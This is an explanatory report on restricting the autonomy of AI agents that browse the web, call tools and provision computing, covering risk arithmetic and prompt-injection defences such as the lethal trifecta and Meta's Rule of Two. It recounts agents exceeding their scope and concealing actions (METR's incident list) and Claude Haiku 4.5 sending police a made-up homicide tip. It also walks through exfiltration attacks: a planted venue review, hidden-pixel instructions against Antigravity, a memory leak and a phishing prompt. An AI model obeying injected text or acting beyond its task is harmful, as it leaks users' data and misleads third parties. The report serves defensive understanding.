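# Limiting the autonomy of AI agents: unsupervised web use, self-directed tool use and self-created computing environments

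## What does it mean for an AI agent to act on its own online?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until the task ends. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can open web pages, send messages, edit files and pay for things, with or without a person watching. Proposals to limit agents' autonomy would restrict what they may do online before a person has decided on it or approved it. People disagree about which actions to restrict and what drawbacks to accept in return.

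The technology is recent. In *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a shift from chat systems that answer in one pass to agents that call other software, browse websites and keep a lasting workspace of files, terminals and logs. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), non-programmers began letting Codex (OpenAI's agent), Claude Code (Anthropic's) and OpenClaw manage their calendars, control their browsers and run scripts on their computers at the beginning of 2026.

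### One task, step by step

Suppose a user types, "Find a room for forty people on a Thursday evening in March, for under £1,500, and book it." The program that surrounds the model adds this request to the model's input, along with a list of available tools and a short description of each. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for outside software to do something. In this case, it requests a web search for event rooms in the city. The surrounding program runs the search and adds the results to the input, and the model runs again on the longer text. Each pass through these steps is one turn of a loop, and the whole sequence of actions on a task is called a trajectory.

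Over the next few turns, the agent opens three venues' pages, rules out one because its room holds only thirty, and checks the user's calendar. Two Thursdays are free, and the user didn't say which to book. The model can ask the user or pick a date itself. It then fills in a booking form that requires a £300 deposit, and again it can ask or go ahead, but going ahead now means spending money. The loop ends when the agent receives a confirmation number.

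A person can come in at any turn, in one of two ways. The model may stop and ask, depending on its training and how clear the request was. Or the surrounding program may hold back a tool call until a person allows or refuses it. This second kind of pause, called an approval prompt, works whether or not the model would have asked. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why the agent stopped to ask in a sample of 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it sought to clarify a vague request, in 12% it asked for missing logins or access, and in 11% it sought approval before acting. These shares are rough because a Claude model sorted the reasons.

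### Three powers

To do most of the booking task, the agent must be able to use the web, which means loading live pages, following links, clicking buttons and typing into forms. Unlike a chatbot that works only from its training, it takes in text written by strangers, and its clicks affect sites that belong to other people.

An agent that can choose and call tools can do more than browse. Many online services offer an API, an interface through which one program uses another's functions or data without a web page. The agent in the example would usually reach the calendar and email account this way. An API for a private account requires a credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves the right to use it. Credentials give the agent the user's authority, so instead of browsing as an anonymous visitor, it can write as the user and spend the user's money. The user grants the tools, but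 the model chooses which to call, in what order and with what inputs. Some agents can also install or write new tools.

Provisioning means starting and configuring computing resources, usually rented from a cloud company. The typical resource is a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which a program can start, copy and delete on demand. An agent doesn't need one to book a room, but an agent told to watch twenty popular venues for cancellations might reasonably rent one and leave a script there that checks every ten minutes. Browsing and tool calls run through computers that somebody else set up. Provisioning gives the agent a place to run code that can outlast the session, and as many such places as the account's budget allows. Developers often run agents inside a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the developer restricts what code can reach. When the agent configures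 the machine, it may also set those restrictions.

These powers overlap more than the definitions suggest, so taking away one tool does not always take away the power. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser with the user's login, or through a tool that runs code and has the right token. Similarly, an agent with a browser and a login for a cloud account can rent a virtual machine through the cloud company's website, even if it has no provisioning tool.

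### Autonomy and capability

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person deciding or approving, while capability is what it is able to do. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that autonomy is a design decision, although people often assume that better models will simply act more on their own. Developers can take the same model, tools and environment and still choose how much the user takes part. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, while one that can only use a calculator but runs unchecked in the background all day has high autonomy and very little capability. Stein makes the same distinction. Voice assistants such as Siri seek the user's input at most steps, while Claude Code can complete many steps from one prompt if its settings allow. This difference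 comes from how they are configured, regardless of the tools each one has.

The essay names each of its five levels after the role left to the user. Its worked example is a research report, but the levels apply to the booking task as follows.

| Level | User's role | How the booking goes | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user searches and chooses. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a venue's page on request. | Full control; the agent acts only when the user invokes it |
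| 2 | Collaborator | They share out a plan. The agent compares prices while the user rings two venues. | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks whether price or distance matters more. | Can comment, pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent picks a venue and stops only for a login, a card number or a yes to the deposit. | Can approve or refuse |
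| 5 | Observer | The agent picks, pays and reports. | An activity log and an emergency off-switch |

A consultant has more influence than an approver, though the difference is easy to underrate because the agent stops for a person's answer in both roles. An agent booking a venue asks a consultant for input before it chooses a hall. It asks an approver only for permission to pay for the hall it has already chosen, and the approver doesn't see the rejected venues without looking for them. An observer isn't asked even for approval. The essay concedes that the risks of fully autonomous agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. It makes exceptions for work so complex that a user's input would make it worse, and for closed environments where actions cannot affect the outside world, but neither exception covers booking a hall with real money.

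The essay's claim seems right in principle, since every row of the table could use the same model and the same tools. In practice, though, developers share the decision about autonomy with users. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but people can switch that off, and Anthropic found that experienced users do so in over 40% of sessions. Capability also affects the essay's proposed measure of autonomy, which is to run an agent on a task alone, add human help until it succeeds, and assign its level from the help it needed. An agent that fails alone because its model is weak could get the same level as one that fails because its developers made it wait for permission. That matters if regulators are ever to rely on such ratings, and the essay does suggest that outside bodies certify an agent's maximum level.

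### What agents have to work with

Working at the UK AI Security Institute, Stein made the largest count of agents' tools. It covers tools that developers publish through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in November 2024 for connecting tools to agents. An MCP "server" is a small program that bundles one or more tools. Stein gathered 73,338 candidates from projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that described themselves as MCP servers, a registry called Smithery and two popular lists. Stein then removed duplicates and projects that no GitHub user had starred, and used a language model to discard entries that were documentation or unrelated code. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created up to February 2026.

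The model then sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. To check the sorting, fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labelled a hundred tools, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time.

About half of the tools that developers had published could only read, and 36% could act, but action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% by February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Tools that control a browser or a whole computer drove most of the rise. Stein also separates narrow tools, which connect to one service, from general-purpose tools, which give access to unconstrained environments such as the web. The general-purpose share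 of downloads grew from 41% to 50%, and 94% of those general-purpose downloads were tools that could act. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. In the booking task, the typical download could look up halls in late 2024 and fill in the form by early 2026.

Agents are also helping to make the tools. The share of new servers with visible traces of an AI coding agent in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. This is mostly people programming with AI help, which is still some way from an agent equipping itself with tools, but it means human effort limits the supply of tools less than it did.

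The sample has real problems. Stein could match only 3,854 servers, about a fifth, to download figures. Downloads show that a tool was installed, not that an agent ever called it, and the method counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A package with one reading tool and nine acting tools therefore raises the action share even if people only use it to read. The sample also leaves out companies' private tools, servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors inside chat apps. Software work makes up 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads, and Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The exact 65% therefore deserves little weight. The upward trend is more reliable, since the same method shows an even steeper rise for company-built tools alone. No version of these numbers can measure autonomy, because a payment tool that requires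 approval counts the same as one that runs unchecked.

### How long agents work unattended

The nearest thing to a direct measure of how much an agent acts on its own is the time from when it starts work to when it stops, whether because it has finished, has a question or the user has interrupted it. Anthropic measured this across interactive Claude Code sessions. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which is some evidence that people's habits were changing as well as the models' abilities.

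AI models could do much more on their own than people were using them for. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, estimated at the time that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a METR figure of at least 16 hours for the later Claude Mythos Preview. These figures measure how long the tasks take a person, and an agent may finish them much faster, so they aren't directly comparable with the 45 minutes.

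More recent figures come from inside the AI companies and mostly add together the hours of many agents running at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that in June the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours a day, while the heaviest 1% of users had it working for about 71 hours a day, which requires several agents running in parallel. By October, OpenAI's researchers averaged 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per person per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). These workplaces are unusually favourable to agent use because their users are experts and face no usage limits. About two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once in the week that Johnston and colleagues studied.

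Success rates on delegated tasks are the closest current measure of unattended work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without human intervention 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI. Some of that gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, found that a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successes at that length.

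## Why would less supervision mean more risk?

An agent that works for hours without a person stepping in may take hundreds of actions that nobody has looked at. The general argument for restricting such agents applies to any model and any set of tools. It has four premises:

1. Some of the actions an agent attempts would do harm.
2. A person who reviews the actions stops some of the harmful ones.
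3. When the person leaves, nothing else takes over that job.
4. Agents act quickly and in large numbers, and some of their actions are irreversible, so people can repair only part of the harm afterwards.

It follows that the same agent, with the same tasks and access, will do more harm unsupervised than supervised. The unsupervised agent could still be safe enough to use, just as driving at 30 miles an hour can be safe enough despite being riskier than driving at 20. The third premise is the easiest to challenge, because developers can replace the person with software limits or automated monitors. The second fails if reviewers approve everything without checking it.

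### Where the harm starts

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risks from agents by whether they start with the user, the model or an outside attacker. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) made almost the same division for Operator, an early agent that worked through a web browser.

Users may ask for something harmful out of malice or carelessness, for instance by telling an agent to bypass a check that annoys them. An approval prompt does little to stop this, since the person who answers it is the one who made the request. A more useful safeguard is another person who might refuse, such as the colleague who would once have had to carry out the request. Agents may be poor substitutes for that colleague. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than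 the same models running as chatbots.

A model misbehaves when it takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. Before releasing Operator, OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes, but the other five, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date, were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. Models have improved a great deal since then. But Anthropic warns that more capable models, although they make fewer mistakes, are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

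Outside attackers can break into the software around an agent or use prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it to make it follow their instructions. A person watching might notice if an agent comparing hotel prices opened the user's email. But an attacker can also trick the person supervising the agent. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher got an Anthropic employee to start Claude Code with a malicious prompt that looked like routine work, so the employee had no reason to object. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent login credentials to an outside address in 24 of those runs.

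So supervision can help against all three sources of harm, but only if the supervisor is not the source and is not deceived by it.

Agents also work quickly and at scale, which leaves people less time to correct mistakes. A person sending forty emails with the wrong price list attached will probably get a puzzled reply before sending the last one, while an agent can send all forty before anyone opens the first. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) adds that the effects of a web agent's actions can accumulate or branch out, and that the agent depends on other companies' scripts and login systems, whose workings are hard to see. People may therefore have to find out how far a mistake has spread before they can undo it.

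### The arithmetic of unreviewed actions

A simple formula shows how these factors combine:

**expected daily loss = n × p × (1 − c) × L**

Here n is the number of actions the agent takes in a day, p is the chance that an action is harmful, c is the share of harmful actions that review catches, and L is the average loss from a harmful action that review misses.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent attempts 2,000 actions a day and that one in 10,000 is harmful. It then attempts a harmful action every five days on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 18% (1 − 0.9999^2000). If review catches 90% of harmful actions, the daily chance that at least one gets through falls to about 2%.

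| | Chance of a failure each day | Loss per failure | Expected daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 18% | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Review catches 90% | 2% | $1 million | $20,000 |
| No review, damage capped | 18% | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Review and cap together | 2% | $10,000 | $200 |

The daily figures can make the risk seem smaller than it is, because the chance of a failure grows with each day the agent runs. Over thirty days, the unreviewed agent is almost certain to cause at least one failure, and even the reviewed agent has a 45% chance of causing one.

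In this example the cap does more good than the reviewer, and it also makes the reviewer less valuable. Review saves $180,000 a day when a failure costs $1 million, but only $1,800 a day once the cap is in place. Reading 2,000 actions at twenty seconds each takes about eleven hours, so with the cap the reviewer's wages become significant relative to the savings.

Anthropic describes the risk of its own agents in similar terms, as the likelihood of a failure and the most damage it could do, which security engineers call the blast radius. Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the blast radius keeps growing as agents become more capable and get more access. In April 2026 the company decided not to ship one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the blast radius too large.

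Behaviour that almost never appears in a single run can be close to certain to appear at least once if there are enough runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, written after Claude models took unintended actions during tests of their hacking skills, noted that such tests favour persistence in working around obstacles and that evaluators run them many thousands of times.

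The term c covers two steps, since the system must show the harmful action to a person and the person must refuse it. OpenAI estimated that mitigations, mainly confirmations, cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test on 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. If that rate also held for its mistakes, and confirmations accounted for the whole reduction, users would have had to refuse about 98% of the bad actions they saw. That seems optimistic, given that Claude Code's users approve about 93% of prompts and pay less attention as they see more of them.

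### What the formula leaves out

Two systems with the same average loss can carry very different risks. Suppose the 2,000 daily actions come from 2,000 copies of one agent, each acting once. If the copies fail independently, their owner loses $1 million about every five days. If they share a flaw that makes all of them fail together on one day in 10,000, the expected loss is still $200,000 a day, but it comes as a single loss of $2 billion. A large company could budget for regular $1 million losses, but a $2 billion loss might bankrupt it.

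Agents that share a base model or the same tools may fail in the same way at the same time, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Evidence of this from deployed systems was still limited. A few models also underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can affect all three at once. Similarly, if a second copy of a model checks the first, it may miss exactly the errors that the first makes.

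Attackers can also raise p. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. A hundred independent attempts would give about 9.5%, so a defence that stops one attempt seems somewhat more likely to stop the next. Repeated attempts still raised the success rate at least fiftyfold, and an attacker who finds something that works may be able to reuse it against other copies of the agent. Attackers also look for the step with the least review and the most to steal, which the formula doesn't capture because it multiplies averages.

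It also assumes that L has a sensible average. If one failure in a thousand costs $10 billion and the rest cost $1 million each, the average is about $11 million, and the rare disaster accounts for roughly 90% of it. At one failure every five days, that disaster would take nearly fourteen years on average to occur. Until then, an estimate of the expected loss based on the records would be less than a tenth of the true figure.

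Some losses may have no upper limit. Bengio and colleagues describe scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would detect the danger in time. Multiplying a disputed probability by an unlimited loss doesn't produce a useful number, so people who take these scenarios seriously tend to argue for firm limits on what agents can access, regardless of the expected loss from everyday use.

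### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell and colleagues go further than the general argument and conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. They rank agents by how much of the program the model controls, whereas the Knight Institute's essay defines its levels of autonomy by the user's role.

| Level | What the model controls | How the paper judges its safety |
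|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Its own output, but nothing about what the program does next | Clear boundaries and full human oversight |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Limited, well-defined risks |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Tools may combine in harmful ways |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and what to do next | Interactions too complex to predict |
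| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | No limit on the possible harm |

The room-booking agent is a multi-step agent on this scale.

The paper then considers how each level affects 14 values. In its closing table, risk rises with autonomy for nine of them: accuracy, consistency, equity, flexibility, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. For the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, humanlikeness, relevance and sustainability), it may or may not rise. An agent that takes on more of the work, for example, saves people more time if it is accurate but leaves them more errors to find and fix if it isn't.

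Mitchell and colleagues consider safety the most important value because it concerns human life and affects the other values. They argue that individually safe-looking steps can combine into something harmful. Reading a customer list and sending an email may each be fine, but emailing the list to a stranger is not. A reviewer who judges one action at a time could approve both steps, and the formula above has the same flaw because it gives each action its own chance of harm. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that an agent working through ordinary screens and menus can delete files or spend money just as its user would, without setting off any alarm.

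Security is why they draw the line at writing code. At the four lower levels, developers control the code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code can create breaches its developers did not foresee.

Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980 as a historical parallel. Computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The incident strongly supports human review when a mistake could start a nuclear war, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent that sorts email needs the same review.

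Mitchell and colleagues also consider the view that full autonomy is worth building. Some supporters hope that strong AI could counterbalance human error and irrationality. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, which might have to be fully autonomous, could help with climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even such an AI should remain under some human control. This reply restates their position more than it defends it, because it leaves open what to do when the human is less reliable than the AI.

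The definition of a fully autonomous agent is a larger difficulty. Claude Code and Codex write and run new code every day, so a literal reading would rule out ordinary programming tools, even when a person approves each command or the code runs in a sealed sandbox. It would also make the paper's finding of "no clear benefit" from fully autonomous agents hard to accept, given how much software people now write with these tools. Other papers define full autonomy much more narrowly. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) holds that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for AI that can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. It gives 12 arguments against such AI and answers six counterarguments. A ban is easier to defend on that definition, but it would not cover today's agents.

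### Is "more autonomy, more risk" a finding?

Mitchell and colleagues write that their analysis "reveals that risks to people increase with the autonomy of a system". They drew levels of autonomy and values from earlier research and product marketing, then reasoned about what could happen at each level. The paper therefore supports the claim by argument, without counting harms or running an experiment. Two of its ratings change between the main discussion and the closing table. Equity goes from a mixed effect to rising risk, and humanlikeness goes the other way. Such changes are understandable because the ratings are judgement calls.

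"Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight," Yoshua Bengio said in remarks reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. That is true almost by definition. Whether less oversight leads to more harm is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed.

Anthropic's study of agents in use rated risk and autonomy separately for groups of similar tasks. The two were largely independent, according to a summary of the results. About 80% of the tool calls had some safeguard, 73% had a human in the loop, and 0.8% were irreversible. Few groups of tasks had both high risk and high autonomy, though Anthropic notes in a caption that this corner of its chart was "not empty".

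These results are weak evidence against the claim because people choose how much freedom to give an agent, and they probably give more where little can go wrong. In the same way, hospital patients with the most nurses are more likely to die, because hospitals assign the most nurses to the sickest patients. The risk ratings are also a Claude model's estimates rather than measurements of actual harm.

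Comparisons over time have a similar problem. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks inside Anthropic doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the models also changed during those months, and a better model can make up for lighter supervision. The numbers don't show how the same model would have done with more supervision.

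METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* bears more directly on whether review can catch harmful actions. In 25 of its incidents, an agent went beyond its intended scope and took steps to conceal something. In five, it took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This supports the second premise, provided that someone does the monitoring. The list can't show how often such incidents happen, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong.

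A proper test would give one agent the same tasks with and without review and compare the harm. OpenAI's estimate for Operator comes closest, but it covers an early agent and a small set of tasks. For now, it is reasonable to assume that a given agent with given access poses more risk when it has more autonomy, but this assumption can't be used to rank different agents by risk.

### Agents with little reach

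Mitchell and colleagues count smart thermostats as AI agents because they learn a household's habits and adjust the temperature unprompted. A smart thermostat may act dozens of times a day without approval, so it has a good deal of autonomy. But the worst result is usually a cold room. Because the loss from a mistake, L, is close to zero, the expected loss stays small however many actions go unreviewed, and asking the owner to approve each one would serve little purpose. There are exceptions. A cold house can be dangerous for a frail person, and a fault in the software that controls a million thermostats could strain the electricity grid.

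The risk from an unsupervised agent therefore depends on how much it can affect. Bengio and colleagues divide this into the importance of the systems it deals with, the channels it can act through, and the actions it is permitted to take. For example, a customer service chatbot has little opportunity to copy itself elsewhere, while an agent with access to cloud computing may be able to create new computing resources.

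The assessment applies the same reasoning to web use. It says that agents that can act "without limitation on the Web or in the physical world" pose elevated risks, and that sandboxing makes agents much easier to oversee but is not always an option when an agent has to act directly in the world. Human review also has limits, because decisions may come too fast for a person and people tend to trust AI more than they should. The assessment judges risk but makes no policy recommendations, so it does not call for a ban.

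Bengio and colleagues cover evidence published before December 2025, and some of their findings are out of date. They found that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, and that the relevant behaviour had appeared in rudimentary form in laboratory settings. By August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) described several incidents in which models had broken through their intended boundaries and acted against real systems without authorisation. People could still stop these models, so the incidents fall short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. But the models had reached systems their developers never meant them to touch, so an agent may be able to do more damage than its intended access suggests.

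## What can go wrong when an agent uses the live web unsupervised?

An agent on the live web reads text written by strangers and acts on websites that belong to other people. The text can make the agent act against its user, for example by sending private files to a thief. Even without an attack, the agent can also harm the people behind a website while trying to finish its task. A safeguard against one of these hazards may not protect against the other.

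### Why an agent may obey a web page

Prompt injection exploits how a language model takes in text. The program around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any page the agent opens into a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that a model can't reliably judge how important an instruction is by where it came from.

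Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no separate channel for data. Developers can mark where a web page begins and ends, and can train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but these measures only make the model less likely to follow them.

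An agent also cannot ignore every instruction on a page, because ordinary pages contain many instructions it needs. For example, a venue's website may tell visitors to use a different form for groups of over thirty, and an agent booking for forty should comply. The model has to judge whether each instruction serves the user's purpose, and attackers write malicious instructions that appear to serve it.

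Suppose an attacker posts a review on a venue's page, claiming that the venue needs the organiser's recent emails before it can confirm a booking and giving an address to send them to. The agent opens the page to check the room's capacity, and the review enters the model's input with the rest of the page. If the model treats the request as a step in the booking, it writes one tool call to fetch the emails and another to send them to the attacker's address. The surrounding program runs both because the user gave the agent access to the email account. The agent then books the room and reports success.

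The user sees a confirmation number and has no reason to look further. The logs may not help much either, since according to Anthropic they show only a successful, authorised call after a theft of this kind. Anthropic therefore favours inspecting what a tool returns before the model reads it. METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught the agents on its list that concealed something, but because of this limit in the logs, that may not be true of agents that an attacker has hijacked.

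In 2025 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated such an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool, as Willison recounts. The attacker hid instructions in letters one pixel high on a web page that offered technical guidance. These instructions led Google's Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out through a second agent that controlled a browser. A person looking at the page would probably have noticed nothing, so watching the agent's screen would have been a poor defence.

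Injected instructions can also persist after an agent leaves the page. Anthropic warns that if one gets into the agent's saved memory or working files, the agent will load it again every time it starts. In a system with several agents, one may read a page containing an injected instruction and repeat it in its summary, which the main agent may trust more than the page itself.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

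An attacker who gets an instruction into the model can steal data only if the agent also has access to private data and a way to send it out. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content (which carries the attacker's instruction) and external communication the "lethal trifecta". An agent that lacks any one of the three can't be used to steal data this way.

Live web access by itself brings two of the three, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The second is easier to miss because people think of opening a page as reading. To load a page, a browser sends the page's address to the website's server. An address can contain almost any text, including somebody's name, so a tool that only loads pages can still leak data to whoever runs the server.

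In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) showed this with Claude's ordinary chat assistant, which can open web pages and keeps a memory of past conversations. Anthropic had foreseen the danger and designed the assistant's page-loading tool to open only exact addresses that the user had typed or its search tool had returned, as Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*. Paul found a way around this protection. While the visible conversation looked harmless, Claude sent Paul's full name, employer and home town (a common answer to security questions) to a server standing in for an attacker's. One successful demonstration doesn't establish how often the attack would work, but it shows that a chat assistant with no special settings can have all three parts of the trifecta.

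Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's idea into a rule for developers. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state (alter something outside itself, for instance by deleting a file or making a payment) or communicate externally

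Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, so the Rule of Two, unlike the lethal trifecta, covers attacks that don't extract data, such as getting an agent to wipe a database or pay a false invoice.

Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents, each of which gives up a different property.

| What the agent gives up | Example | How the developer enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | A coding agent that changes a company's internal systems | Filters everything the agent reads according to who wrote it |
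| Sensitive systems and private data | A research assistant that browses widely and fills in forms | Runs the browser in a sandbox with none of the user's logins |
| Freedom to change state or communicate | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details | Has a person confirm each booking or payment, and limits which addresses the agent may open |

An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. It might browse the open web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens any private files. By then it may have read a malicious instruction, but it can no longer send out what it finds in those files.

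The booking agent from the earlier example has all three properties. It reads venues' websites, has access to the user's calendar and email, and can submit forms and pay deposits. Most personal assistants worth having would also need all three, so the advice for such agents matters. Willison tells people who connect their own tools to avoid the combination entirely. Meta permits it under supervision, either through a person's approval or some other reliable check.

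Meta's exception seems the more realistic policy, because people want assistants that can look something up and then act on it. But it relies heavily on the person approving. Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning, and Anthropic's finding that Claude Code's users pay less attention as prompts accumulate suggests that this will be common. The kind of request probably matters too, since most people can judge whether to pay £300 to a named venue, but few could tell whether a long web address contains their data.

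An agent that follows the rule can still fall for an injection. The rule limits the damage, but Meta says it doesn't address lesser results, such as a false statement in the agent's answer. It also doesn't cover spam or the agent's own mistakes, which matter more once other people's websites are involved.

### How often attacks succeed

In October 2025, Meta described prompt injection as "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" (large language models). By June of that year, Willison had listed 17 cases from roughly the previous two years, affecting products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, xAI and others. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Such a fix protects users against that particular attack, but the model may be just as likely to follow instructions on the next malicious page. The list shows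 that the weakness was widespread among developers, but it can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed because it includes only successful ones.

Measuring how often attacks succeed requires attacking an agent repeatedly and counting the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 rose from about 0.1% with a single attempt to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

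The measured success rate after 100 attempts is lower than the 9.5% that independent attempts would give, although an adaptive attacker can learn from each failure and should do better. This is probably because the attempts are not equally likely to succeed. Suppose that one attempt in 70 succeeded in 7% of the test scenarios and no attempt ever succeeded in the other 93%. The success rate would be 0.1% for a single attempt and 5.3% after 100, close to what Anthropic reported. An attacker who found one of the weak tasks would then succeed about three times in four within 100 attempts, but repeating an attack on a well-defended task would never work.

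These numbers are invented to fit the results, and other patterns would fit too. But they show why an average can mislead the owner of a particular agent, whose tasks may be among the weak ones. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5, and their rates may differ.

It is harder to say whether 0.1% is low enough. Willison dismisses commercial filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". Such filters would miss 5% of attacks, which is fifty times the rate at which single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7. A rate of 0.1% may well be low enough for one user. Suppose that one web page in 10,000 carries an attack and an agent opens 1,000 pages a day. Attackers would then hijack that agent about once every 27 years. But a company running a million such agents would have about 100 hijackings a day, which it could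 not reasonably ignore.

That calculation also assumes that attacks succeed more or less at random. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the same malicious prompt worked in 24 of 25 runs. An employee had pasted it in, so the model had more reason to trust it than text from a web page. Still, the exercise suggests that success depends a good deal on wording, and an attacker could copy wording that works onto thousands of pages.

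### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed cases in which Claude models had done things on real websites that they should not have done. The models were carrying out tests and ordinary research tasks, and nobody had injected instructions.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case in detail. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description of the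 killer. The model submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty.

Anthropic's instructions ruled out logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms altogether. A list of forbidden actions covers only the actions its writer thought of, and the writer can't know what an agent will find on randomly chosen pages. An instruction to read pages without submitting anything would have covered the police form, even if no one at Anthropic had anticipated it.

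The Rule of Two would not have helped, at least as Bot Mutiny describes the task. The agent read untrusted pages and could submit forms, but it had no apparent need for private data or sensitive systems. The agent closely resembles Meta's research assistant, which may fill in forms across the web without supervision because it has none of the user's secrets. The rule protects the people whose data the agent holds, but here the agent's actions affected the Philadelphia police.

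The police said the tip arrived at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the department on 7 October according to press reports, or 8 October according to Anthropic's own report. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Nearly all of the delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened, so faster reporting would have saved little more than a week. Earlier discovery would have required a person or program to check what the agent was submitting.

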